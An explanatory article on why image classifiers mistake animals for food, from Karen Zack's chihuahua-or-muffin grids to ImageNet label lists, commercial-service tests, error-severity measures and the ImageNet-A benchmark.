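# Why image recognition systems mistake animals for food, and what such errors show about machine and human perception

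## What does an image classifier do, and where does the animal-or-food test come from?

Image recognition is the branch of computing concerned with naming what a picture shows. The standard program for this is the image classifier, which takes a picture and returns labels from a fixed list, each with a score. On the field's standard test, classifiers have matched trained people since about 2015. But they still make mistakes that seem absurd to people, most famously mixing up animals and food.

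The pictures behind those examples began as a joke. Karen Zack, who worked in media production in Portland, Oregon, and tweeted as @teenybiscuit, posted "duckling or plantain?", a grid mixing photographs of the two, on 20 November 2015. She posted four more grids in March 2016, which Boston 25 News reproduced with their dates: labradoodle or fried chicken on 3 March, puppy or bagel on 8 March, sheepdog or mop on 9 March, and chihuahua or muffin on 10 March. Know Your Meme's *Puppy or Bagel* (2016) dates the chihuahua grid a day earlier, probably because of time zones, and reports that it got more than 19,900 retweets in its first 24 hours.

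Zack found all the photographs by searching Google for animals and for food, and paired them when she spotted a resemblance, as she explained in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Puppy or bagel?*. The first grid came from an album of ducklings that reminded her of plantains on the stove. She then saved 16 mixed pictures to her phone and posted a screen capture of the thumbnails, according to Barnes in *Hilarious Twitter Ingeniously Pairs Pictures of Animals with the Foods They Look Like*. The small, tight crops strengthen the resemblance because they reduce a chihuahua to two dark eyes and a dark nose on a tan background, and a blueberry muffin to a few berries on the same tan. The grids are not a random sample of dogs and baked goods, since Zack selected and cropped the pictures to make people hesitate. NPR's *Canine Or Cuisine?* said some were hard to sort out.

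People linked the grids to AI almost at once. That same March, somebody collected them on the image site Imgur under the title "Deep Learning Training Set", according to Business Insider's *The Internet is going nuts over these pictures comparing animals to baked goods*. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) The blog post *On Labradoodles and Fried Chicken* describes an early test of several grids on a commercial recognition program. Mariya Yao, who later tested six such services on the chihuahua grid, wrote that people in the AI industry, including Yao, commonly show it in presentations.

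### From pixels to scores

A digital picture is a grid of points, called pixels, stored as numbers. In the grey pictures that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes first, each pixel holds one whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is a list of 1,440,000 numbers. Nothing in that list marks where a dog stops and a cushion starts. Stanford's CS231n lecture *Image Classification* (2025) calls the distance between those numbers and a word like "cat" the "semantic gap".

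The simplest classifier crosses the gap by multiplication and addition. It multiplies every number in the picture by a weight, adds up the results, and does this once for each label with a different set of weights. Dhruv Batra, in a set of lecture slides, works through a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and a constant of 1.1 goes on at the end:

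0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

With their own weights, "dog" comes to 437.9 and "ship" to about 61, so the classifier's answer is "dog".

The weakness of this scheme is that each weight belongs to one position in the picture, so if a dog moves to the left, different weights apply to it. The convolutional network, the design that dominated image recognition through the 2010s, avoids this problem by using filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three, that the network applies at every position. A filter for a slanted edge therefore gives a high number wherever the edge is, as Calvin University's *Vision and Perspectives* explains. The outputs form a new grid, and the next layer applies its own filters to that grid. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the grid so that each number represents a larger area of the original picture.

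A feature is any measurable property of a picture that a model uses to choose its answer. Stacked layers can build complicated features out of simple ones. In an example from USC lecture slides, tiny patches form lines, lines form an antler, antlers help to form a head, and the head helps to form a moose. AlexNet, the network that won the main recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in its first layer, smaller filters in later layers, and a final layer of 1,000 scores, one per label.

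The moose example is simplified for teaching, though. Nobody writes the filters by hand, and nothing in the design guarantees that a middle layer will respond to heads rather than to, say, brown fur. The network may end up using fur if that is enough to get the right answer on the training pictures.

### From scores to confidence

Raw scores can be negative and can be any size, so the last step turns them into shares that add up to 1. The usual formula for this is the softmax. If the scores for K labels are s₁ to s_K, the share of label i is

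pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K))

where exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. That share is the classifier's confidence in the label. Suppose that a classifier has only three labels and that a picture gets scores of 5, 4 and 1:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| chihuahua | 5 | 148.4 | 72% |
| bagel | 4 | 54.6 | 27% |
| mop | 1 | 2.7 | 1% |

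The exponentials add up to 205.7, and each label's confidence is its exponential divided by that sum. A one-point lead in score over "bagel" gives "chihuahua" almost three times the confidence.

The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −95, −96 and −99 would produce the same percentages, even if such low scores meant that the picture hardly resembled anything on the list. Confidence in "dog" therefore reflects how that label scored against the others on the list, not how doglike the picture is. Confidence also may not match how often the classifier is right. Ideally, as Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, 60% of the answers that a classifier gives with 60% confidence would be correct, but how close a given classifier comes to this has to be measured.

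Training sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random. The program runs labelled photographs through the network and computes a penalty for each, usually the negative logarithm of the confidence given to the correct label. In the example above, the penalty is 0.33 if the picture shows a chihuahua and 1.33 if it shows a bagel. A procedure called gradient descent, which Wehrwein explains for students in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many passes over the photographs, the correct labels tend to receive the highest confidence. Because the penalty depends only on the label, any feature that predicts the label will lower it, even one that has nothing to do with the animal.

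The score list covers every label, even implausible ones. More than five years before Zack's tweets, a University of Tokyo entry to the 2010 recognition contest correctly identified a photograph of mashed potato with its first guess. Its next four guesses, in order, were cauliflower, durian, french fries and Chihuahua.

### A list with no muffin on it

Most classifiers in the research literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version in general use has 1,000 labels, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, according to the *Dataset Card for ImageNet* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. ImageNet's makers first chose the labels, then collected candidate pictures for each one from Flickr and search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks,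 to check that each picture contained the object named by its label.

The animal-or-food test depends a good deal on which labels are on the list. The list has Chihuahua, bagel, pretzel, guacamole, banana and mop. It has no muffin, cupcake, fried chicken, plantain or labradoodle, although it has the Labrador retriever and three sizes of poodle. Of Zack's five grids, only "puppy or bagel" and "sheepdog or mop" have suitable labels for both halves, and the puppy must belong to a listed breed.

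The list has 118 dog breeds and about 45 foods and drinks. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2*, the official version of the list, shows that 89 of the 90 labels new in 2012 are dog breeds. The other is the dhole, an Asian wild dog.

A classifier with this list cannot label a muffin correctly. It also has no "none of these" option, so it returns whichever label scores highest. The three-label example shows that changing the list alone can change the answer. Removing "bagel" raises the confidence in "chihuahua" from 72% to 98%, while removing "chihuahua" instead makes the classifier label the picture "bagel" with 95% confidence. In both cases, the picture, the way the classifier processes it, and the scores for the remaining labels stay the same.

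One possible remedy is to add a label for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such a "reject option" was fairly common before neural networks, but that neural networks need additional training on images that fit none of the other labels. The common substitute is to distrust any answer with low confidence. They tested three alternatives on photographs of things outside the label list, and none did substantially better than confidence alone.

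Some programs don't have this gap. Commercial services use their own lists of labels, and those that Google's service returned to Yao included "muffin". A list can also be much shorter. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the Dog vs. Food (a.k.a. Dog Food) Dataset* describes a training set, in the spirit of Zack's grids, with only the labels dog, chicken and muffin. If a classifier with only those three labels is given a photograph of a bicycle, its confidences in them will still add up to 100%.

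People also find the 1,000 labels hard to use. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), found the task so difficult for untrained people that they relied mainly on annotators who had studied the list. With the five guesses per picture that the contest allowed, one trained annotator got 5.1% of the pictures wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. A second annotator, on a smaller set, got about 12% wrong against the network's 5.8%. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a Microsoft team reported a network that beat the 5.1% figure, but did not take this as evidence that machines recognise everyday objects better than people do. Much of the human error came from confusing similar kinds, with some 120 sorts of dog in the data, and from not knowing that a label existed.

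### Newer designs

Since 2020, many image classifiers have used a different network, the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others. It can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer, while a convolutional network works outwards from small neighbourhoods. As a classifier, it still produces one score per label and applies a softmax to the scores.

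A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in words, so it is not tied to a fixed list of labels. Typically, one network turns the picture into lists of numbers. A language model then processes these along with the words of the question and produces its reply piece by piece. It can answer "muffin" even if nobody put that word on a list, and it can also answer "I'm not sure".

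Researchers have also used Zack's joke to test these models. *Muffin or Chihuahua?* (2024) tests them with pictures made of several panels. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) credit Zack's tweet for the idea behind their 3,600 test pictures, which range from a single photograph to a 16-by-16 grid. The model has to either decide whether a numbered cell holds a muffin or a chihuahua, or find the only muffin in the grid. A "muffin or chihuahua" question again more or less limits the model to a fixed list of answers, this time with only two.

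### Three kinds of error

Stories about machines that take animals for food tend to run three different things together.

Sometimes people alter a picture on purpose to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and the alteration is often too slight for people to notice. In a famous case, a classifier labelled a cat "guacamole". Because people deliberately search for these errors, they don't show how often classifiers mislabel ordinary photographs.

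Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that people recognize easily but classifiers get absurdly wrong, such as a dragonfly labeled "banana". They are far from typical, because researchers choose them for the classifiers' failures, so a high error rate on such a collection is partly a result of the selection. But since people can see clearly what the photographs show, ambiguity cannot explain the mistakes. This makes them better evidence than any muffin photograph that classifiers rely on something people do not.

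The joke in Zack's grids is that the pictures look alike, which slows people down too. When a program labels a blueberry muffin as a dog, the cause may be an odd way of processing pictures, a label list without muffins, or a muffin that looks a lot like a dog. To tell these causes apart, someone has to give the program a list that includes "muffin", show people the same crops at the same size and for a comparably short time, and count the mistakes both make.

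## How often do machines take an animal for food?

In the best-known trial of the chihuahua-and-muffin picture, no machine mistook a dog for food. In September 2017, Yao cut Zack's grid into its 16 tiles, eight of dogs and eight of muffins, and sent each tile to six commercial image recognition services. The website TOPBOTS (2017) published the full output. Every service recognised every dog. Their mistakes were identifying muffins as animals or toy animals.

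### Six services and sixteen tiles

The services belonged to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Clarifai and Cloudsight. Most of them returned several labels per picture, each with a score between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax shares, these scores do not add up to 1, since "food", "pastry" and "muffin" can all be right at once. Clarifai gave seven labels a score of 1.00 for a single muffin.

Microsoft's service also wrote a caption, and Cloudsight's returned only a caption. Cloudsight's captions came partly from people, as the TOPBOTS article explains. They took 14 seconds on average, against one or two for the other services, and one of them reads "cupckae", which looks like a typing slip. A count of machine errors should therefore leave Cloudsight out. That leaves 40 answers for the dogs and 40 for the muffins:

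| Service | Dogs recognised | Muffins with an animal or toy as the main answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | none |
| IBM | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | none, but one tie between a fruit and a fruit fly |
| Google | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | "snout" and "dog breed group" |
| Clarifai | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | "cute" and "dog" |
| Microsoft (captions) | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | stuffed animal (twice), teddy bear, animal |

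Six of the 40 muffin answers (15%) mistook the muffin for an animal, and four of those six came from Microsoft's captions. Those four are uncertain because Microsoft's labels and captions sometimes disagreed. One muffin got the caption "a close up of a stuffed animal" with a score of 0.55, while the labels for the same tile included "food" at 0.87 and "bread" at 0.74. Microsoft's service took only one muffin for an animal if we count only its labels.

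No muffin fooled all the services. The one that Google's service labelled "snout" was also hard for IBM's, which scored "medlar fruit" and "fruit fly" equally, at 0.50, and Cloudsight skipped it as too blurry. But Microsoft's captioned it "a close up of food", with a score of 0.90. Clarifai's service labelled a different muffin "dog", at 0.99, and Microsoft's captioned that one as an animal, but Google's top label for it was "muffin", at 0.91.

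The tally in Yao's article differs slightly from the services' output. Yao writes that Google's service put "muffin" first on six of seven muffins, but it did so on seven of eight. Yao also counts three bad captions from Microsoft's service and omits a fourth, "a close up of an animal", which had the highest score of the four. The article correctly reports that only Google's service put "muffin" first, but on six tiles Amazon's service gave "Muffin" the same score as its first label. The tied labels appear in alphabetical order, so "Bread" was listed first.

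Yao also writes that "a human toddler beats deep learning" at telling food from dogs, but he did not test toddlers or any other people. Amazon's service never confused animals with food. Its labels included "Chihuahua" for all eight dogs and "Muffin" for all eight muffins, so a toddler could at best have tied with it.

Yao also tested trick photographs. Google's service scored a tray of dog-shaped cupcakes higher as "dog like mammal" (0.89) than as "cake" (0.79), and Clarifai's returned both "food" and "mammal" with scores above 0.95. It is hard to call either answer wrong, since the cakes were made to look like dogs. Another photograph showed a real chihuahua with a muffin. Of the five automatic services, only IBM's detected any food in it, and its labels for the food were takoyaki, gyoza and cannoli.

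### The grid after 2017

In *Deep Learning Approach for Very Similar Objects Recognition*, Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin (2018) described a classifier with two labels, chihuahua and muffin. They took a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, kept its filters and replaced its final layers. This method, called transfer learning, needs far fewer pictures than training from scratch because the network already has filters for edges, textures and parts. They used 500 photographs of each kind, reported close to 98% accuracy and said the problem was fully solved.

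The 98% accuracy is too high if the network was tested on pictures it had been trained on. The researchers collected 1,000 pictures and report using 1,000 for training, but they do not explain where the 300 test pictures came from. Guessing between two labels would also give the right answer about half the time. Still, the result makes it unlikely that chihuahuas and muffins are especially difficult for a convolutional network that has both labels and a few hundred examples of each.

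They also compared their network with five commercial services on six pictures. Most of the services' scores match those in Yao's output, so the pictures are probably tiles from the grid. The comparison makes Microsoft's service look better than it was, because it lists "bread" for two muffins that Microsoft's captions described as stuffed animals.

By 2024, researchers could show a vision-language model a whole grid at once. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) describes a test that used two of Zack's grids, chihuahua or muffin and labradoodle or fried chicken, and asked what each of the 16 cells contained. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 got every cell right in both grids and Google's Gemini Pro got half of them right. However, Gemini Pro's printed answers match GPT-4's in 8 of 16 cells on the chicken grid and 12 of 16 on the muffin grid, which is more than half overall if GPT-4's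 answers are taken as the key.

The answers for the muffin grid show where those four cells went wrong:

| Row | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | muffin, dog, muffin, dog | muffin, dog, muffin, dog |
| 2 | dog, muffin, dog, muffin | dog, muffin, dog, muffin |
| 3 | muffin, dog, muffin, dog | dog, muffin, dog, muffin |
| 4 | dog, muffin, dog, muffin | dog, muffin, dog, muffin |

All four errors are in the third row, where Gemini Pro repeated the order of the second. On the chicken grid, it repeated the order of the first row in every row below, which made every cell in the last two rows wrong. Across the two grids, it labelled two chihuahuas as muffins and four labradoodles as fried chicken. These errors look more like a failure to keep track of position, or the continuation of a pattern, than confusion between dogs and food, because real confusion would probably scatter errors around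 the grid instead of filling whole rows.

GPT-4's perfect score is less impressive because dogs and food alternate along each row in both grids, so a model that recognises one cell can guess the rest of the row. The pictures had also been on the web for almost eight years, often with captions, and may have been in the training data. Some open models did much worse. One listed 17 cells and answered "Dogs" for all of them.

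The MultipanelVQA benchmark in *Muffin or Chihuahua?* separates recognition from layout more carefully. The idea came from the observation that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, could tell a muffin from a chihuahua in a single photograph but struggled when the same photographs were in a grid. The benchmark has 6,600 items, each with a multi-panel picture, a question and an answer. Most of the pictures are artificial arrangements of two to eight photographs on many subjects, and 300 items use real posters and web pages. People correctly answered 99% of the questions on the real pictures and 96% on the artificial ones. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored about 78% and 76% respectively.

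For the artificial pictures, the researchers used only photographs that the models had interpreted correctly when shown alone, so any mistake had to come from combining them. Every model improved when the researchers removed the neighbouring panels without moving or resizing the target. Enlarging the target to fill the picture then brought the models back to perfect scores, but for most models this second gain was smaller than the first. Small size therefore caused some of the errors, but interference from the other panels usually caused more.

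Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of question. When asked whether any or all of the panels showed a certain thing, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time on the artificial pictures, compared with 97% for people. When asked to choose the position of the panel that matched a description, it was right only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for people and about 24% for guessing. So a model can recognise every muffin in a grid and still be poor at saying where they are.

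Published results for Zack's own grid seem to stop around this point, and the models tested are several generations old. Helm and Gurevych's 2026 test, which ranges from one photograph to 256, makes it possible to separate problems with recognition from problems with layout in newer models too.

### Ordinary photographs

Zack picked the tiles because they were confusing, so results on the grid can't show how often classifiers make the mistake in general. Measuring that requires a large set of photographs not chosen for their resemblance to something else, and a count of which labels the classifier mixes up.

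Researchers usually present such counts in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Each cell holds the share of the row's pictures that got that answer, and correct answers lie on the diagonal. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels the table would have a million cells, so Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, grouped 253 of the labels into ten broad classes, such as dog, bird, fruit and truck. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, to choose among the ten.

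Part of their table is below, with the number of test pictures added. Each full row adds up to 100%, which confirms that the rows are the true classes.

| True class | Answer: dog | Answer: fruit | Answer: fungus | Answer: insect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (5,800 pictures) | 97.74% | 0.19% | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Fruit (350) | 0.57% | 91.71% | 0.29% | 5.14% |
| Fungus (350) | 2.29% | 1.43% | 94.00% | 1.43% |
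| Insect (1,350) | 0.59% | 1.33% | 0.67% | 95.63% |

The network classified 11 of the 5,800 dogs as fruit and 7 as fungi, or about three in a thousand altogether. This overstates the rate for food, because many fungi are not edible. None of the ten classes covers baked goods, so the table has no data on muffins or bagels.

Across all five animal classes (birds, cats, dogs, insects and monkeys), the network labelled 62 of 10,800 pictures (0.6%) as fruit or fungus. Insects account for 27 of the 62. Insects sit on fruit and mushrooms, so some of these photographs may well show both.

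The network made the opposite mistake at about ten times the rate, taking 42 of the 700 fruits and fungi (6%) for animals. Yao's test showed the same imbalance. The mix of training pictures may be the reason, since 85% were of animals and only 6% were of fruit and fungi. In training, a network minimizes its average penalty on ambiguous pictures by matching its confidence in each answer to how often that answer has been right for similar pictures. If most of the training pictures show animals, the network will tend to label doubtful ones as animals. ImageNet's full list also has more labels for animals, with 398 compared to about 45 for food and drink. Nobody outside the companies knows what the commercial services trained on, so we can only guess whether this also explains the muffin errors.

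Most mistakes were much less strange. The network mistook 18% of trucks for cars and 8% of cars for trucks. Overall, it chose the right broad class 96.5% of the time. When Wen and colleagues trained the same kind of network to choose among all 253 detailed labels, accuracy fell to 71%. Roughly one mistake in eight confused two broad classes, and the rest were within a class, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another.

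### How far is a chihuahua from a bagel?

Ordinary accuracy counts all these mistakes equally, so labeling a chihuahua "papillon", another small dog, lowers a classifier's score as much as labeling it "bagel". To tell the two apart, researchers use WordNet, the source of ImageNet's labels, which is a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from the general to the specific. They measure a mistake's severity by the height of the lowest point in the tree that has both the true label and the classifier's answer beneath it. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, define the height of a point as the number of steps from it down to the furthest label below.

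A much simplified tree shows how this works. Suppose that "chihuahua" and "papillon" come under "toy dog", that "toy dog" and "hound" come under "dog", that "dog" and "cat" come under "animal", and that "animal" and "food" come under "thing". The labels themselves have height 0, and each level above adds 1. If the picture shows a chihuahua, the possible mistakes score as follows:

| Answer | Lowest shared point | Severity |
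|---|---|---|
| papillon | toy dog | 1 |
| beagle | dog | 2 |
| tabby cat | animal | 3 |
| bagel | thing | 4 |

WordNet has many more levels but works the same way. The measure depends only on meaning, not on appearance. If the tree also had a branch for machines under "thing", labelling the chihuahua "truck" would also score 4, even though a close-up of a chihuahua's face looks much more like a bagel than a truck.

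The tree can also be used to avoid absurd answers. Suppose that a classifier looks at a picture and gives "bagel" 40% confidence, "chihuahua" 35% and "papillon" 25%. Normally the answer would be "bagel". But the expected severity of an answer is the sum of its distances from the other labels, each weighted by the confidence in that label:

- bagel: 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.40
- chihuahua: 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85
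- papillon: 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.95

A rule that picks the answer with the lowest expected severity of error would choose "chihuahua", because 60% of the confidence is on dogs. Karthik and colleagues revived this old rule for neural networks and proved that it never changes an answer that has more than 50% confidence. But if the picture does show a bagel, the rule replaces a correct answer with an absurd one.

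In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found that well-known networks tested on ImageNet made far fewer mistakes than their predecessors, but that the severity of those mistakes had stayed "fairly unchanged". Absurd mistakes had therefore not disappeared first as classifiers improved. They suspected that training was partly the cause, because the usual penalty doesn't distinguish between a near miss and an absurd mistake.

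Absurd answers become rarer when a system makes fewer mistakes, even if they remain the same share of those mistakes. For example, if one mistake in ten is absurd and the error rate falls from 40% to 20%, absurd answers fall from 4% of all pictures to 2%.

Karthik and colleagues point out that average severity can also be misleading because it divides by the number of mistakes. If a classifier with ten mistakes of severity 4 makes ten more of severity 1, its average drops from 4 to 2.5, and it looks better although it has become worse. The researchers found that several methods designed to produce milder mistakes had mostly just added mild ones. Conversely, a network that gets better at telling dog breeds apart loses its mildest mistakes, so its average severity goes up even if it makes no more absurd mistakes than before.

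### Faulty labels and real mistakes

All these figures assume that the label on the photograph is right, and often it isn't. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation pictures in ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes. The specialists found that 12.3% had the wrong label. The error rate was highest for reptiles, at 27%, and lowest for birds, at 7%. In 1.4% of the pictures, the animal was a stuffed toy or some other likeness.

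Some faults come from the labels themselves. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the pictures under that label include wild cats from the Americas and many actual tigers. When they ran a vision-language model on the training pictures for "tiger cat", it classified 24% of them as "tiger", which they believe is about the true proportion. A classifier that recognises a tiger in a test picture labelled "tiger cat" is marked wrong.

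Other photographs show several things from the list at once but have only one label. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation pictures are like this. If a photograph labelled with a dog breed also shows a bowl of oranges, the answer "orange" counts as an error, and a confusion matrix records it as a dog mistaken for fruit. Some of the 11 dogs in the table above may be such cases.

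Correcting the labels is hard. Several research groups have tried, and their reviews overlap on 57% of the validation pictures. But Kisel and colleagues found that the groups' labels matched on only 33% of the whole set, so they disagreed on just over two in five of the pictures that more than one group had reviewed. Where they agreed, the original label was right about 94% of the time.

The most thorough study of the errors that remain once faulty labels are corrected is *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google. They reviewed every mistake that a very large vision transformer, with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, made on about 20,000 validation pictures. The pictures already had corrected labels that allow for several objects, and by those labels the model made 676 mistakes.

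Five reviewers went through the doubtful cases separately, then argued about the ones they disagreed on. Sometimes they had to do research. The model labelled one photograph "taxi", but only the car's yellow paint marked it as one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same type of car with the same style of number plate, which showed that the model was right.

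They decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the picture was unclear, or the original label was faulty. The paper's title comes from a photograph labelled "dough" that the model classified as "bagel". The photograph shows an unbaked bagel, and whether that counts as a bagel is more a question of definition than of computer vision.

That left 378 real mistakes. The reviewers judged 155 of them, or 41%, to be major, meaning that a person who knew the labels would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, the model classified another photograph labelled "dough" as "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the shape of the pieces. The 155 major mistakes make up less than 1% of the 20,000 pictures, and they include mistakes of every kind, not just those between animals and food.

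The reviewers also sorted the 378 mistakes by type:

| Type of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Confusing two similar things on the list | 64% |
| Choosing the nearest label for something not on the list | 14% |
| Naming something absent, often because of the surroundings | 14% |
| Missing an unusual example of its kind | 8% |

The model most often confused two kinds of lizard with each other and two kinds of lemur with each other, five times each. Most other pairs came up only once or twice, so the model had no particular problem with dogs and baked goods that more training pictures could fix.

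Some of the mistakes look far more absurd than they are. The model answered "hamster" for a photograph labelled "syringe". The photograph also shows a chinchilla, a furry rodent that is not on ImageNet's list, and "hamster" is about as close as the list allows. Measured by distance in the tree, this is still a terrible mistake, and a reader who saw only the two labels would think the model could not tell an animal from medical equipment.

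The same study compared models with trained people on 1,000 of the pictures, counting an answer as correct if it named anything shown. The best person scored 97.4%, the large transformer 97.8%, and a second model, Greedy Soups, 98.6%. On objects, a category that includes food but excludes animals and other living things, the person was still slightly ahead of Greedy Soups, with 99.0% against 98.8%. So on the half of the problem where Yao's services made mistakes, a well-prepared person was still as good as the best classifiers of 2022.

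Greedy Soups also made fewer mistakes on the full set, 249 compared with the first model's 378. About 36% of its mistakes were major, or roughly 89, compared with 41%, or 155, for the first model. Vasudevan and colleagues could not rule out that the drop in the share was due to chance, and found no good evidence that stronger models get rid of their worst mistakes first. That agrees with Bertinetto's result, but two models are limited evidence.

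Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, extended the comparison to 962 models by replacing the reviewers with a program. The program first discards answers that are right for some object in the picture. It then checks each remaining mistake for an explanation, starting with the mildest: the label is similar to the correct one, the picture shows a similar thing that is missing from the list of labels, the object is an unusual example of its kind, or the label names something that often appears with the object shown. Mistakes with none of these explanations count as severe failures, as 62 of the large transformer's 378 mistakes did. Where both the program and the human reviewers had assigned a type, they agreed 73% of the time.

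Across the 962 models, severe failures made up a smaller share of mistakes as accuracy rose. For man-made objects, the share fell about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy passed 80%. Models trained on more pictures also made fewer severe mistakes than equally accurate models trained on fewer.

This seems to contradict Bertinetto and colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. Bertinetto and colleagues accepted only the original label, so an answer that named a second object in the photograph counted as a mistake, often a severe one. In an example from Peychev and colleagues, a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. "Barn" is a correct answer, but it is very far from "ox" in WordNet's tree. Such cases make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes as models improve, up to 60%. They could easily have kept the average severity high in 2019 while truly absurd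 answers were becoming rarer. Many of the networks available then had also not got far past 80% accuracy, where the steeper fall begins. The later study is therefore better evidence on whether absurd mistakes decline, and it indicates that they decline faster than mistakes in general.

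## Which unaltered photographs get absurd answers, and what part does the background play?

Severe mistakes are rare on ordinary test sets. Peychev and colleagues' program found only 62 in the large transformer's answers to about 20,000 pictures, too few to show much about their causes. To study such mistakes, researchers have to look for more. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by building ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong but that people can mostly recognise.

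### Filtering out the easy pictures

The researchers first cut ImageNet's 1,000 labels to 200, so that almost any mistake between two of them would be glaring. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle reveals much more about a classifier's faults than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They also dropped rare classes such as "snow leopard", and classes such as "valley" that often appear in the background of other subjects. The final 200 include Chihuahua, guacamole, pretzel, hot dog and banana, but not bagel.

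They then downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife, and used the labels that users had supplied. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified ten different crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.

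Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, came up so often that they would have crowded out the others, so the researchers kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the labels spent several months picking out clear photographs that showed only one of the listed things.

For dragonflies, the process began with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks got wrong left 8,925, or 11%, and allowing no more than 15 pictures per confusion reduced these to 1,452. The 1,452 must therefore include at least 97 different wrong answers, about half of the list. The students chose 80 of the remaining photographs, about one in a thousand of the original number, although they could have chosen hundreds more.

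### From 2% to 92.6%

The two networks used to filter the images scored 0% on ImageNet-A by design, but other networks did hardly better. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the filtering, got about 2% right, about 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Random guessing among the 200 labels would get 0.5% right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

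Most of the usual remedies did little. Altering the training pictures, for example by pasting pieces of one photograph into another, raised accuracy to 7.3% at best. Training a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many pictures raised it to 11.4%. Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A itself gave no clear improvement on the remaining 20%, presumably because the mistakes are so varied that correcting some does little to correct others. Changes to the models' design helped more, and the best vision transformer in the paper reached 28.2%.

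Much larger collections of training pictures made a bigger difference. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures before training them on ImageNet. They did far better on ImageNet-A than a network trained on ImageNet alone, but for networks of the same design, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose only from 79.3% to 82.2%.

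*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports one of the highest published scores, 92.6%, for the largest of a family of models from Meta. Each model has one network for pictures and another for text, trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures from the web to produce similar representations for a picture and its caption. To classify a photograph, the model picks the label whose name has the representation closest to the photograph's.

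| Version | Ordinary ImageNet pictures | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Medium | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Large | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The large version was 7 points more accurate than the small one on ordinary pictures and 30 points more accurate on ImageNet-A. The larger versions also use higher-resolution pictures, so they differ in more than network size. The scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because ordinary ImageNet uses all 1,000 labels, including many dog breeds, while ImageNet-A is normally scored on 200.

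*IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) compared five recent models under the same conditions. They scored between 79.9% and 90.2% on ImageNet-A, and the medium version of Meta's model scored highest. The best models are therefore about level with the estimate for the graduate students. However, ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so models trained on billions of web pictures may have seen some of them before. Even so, the 2% figure describes the networks of 2019 and no longer represents the state of machine vision.

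### Squirrels, shovels and a swimming alligator

The best-known cases come from ResNet-50, which classified a fox squirrel as a sea lion and a dragonfly as a manhole cover, both with 99% confidence. It also classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

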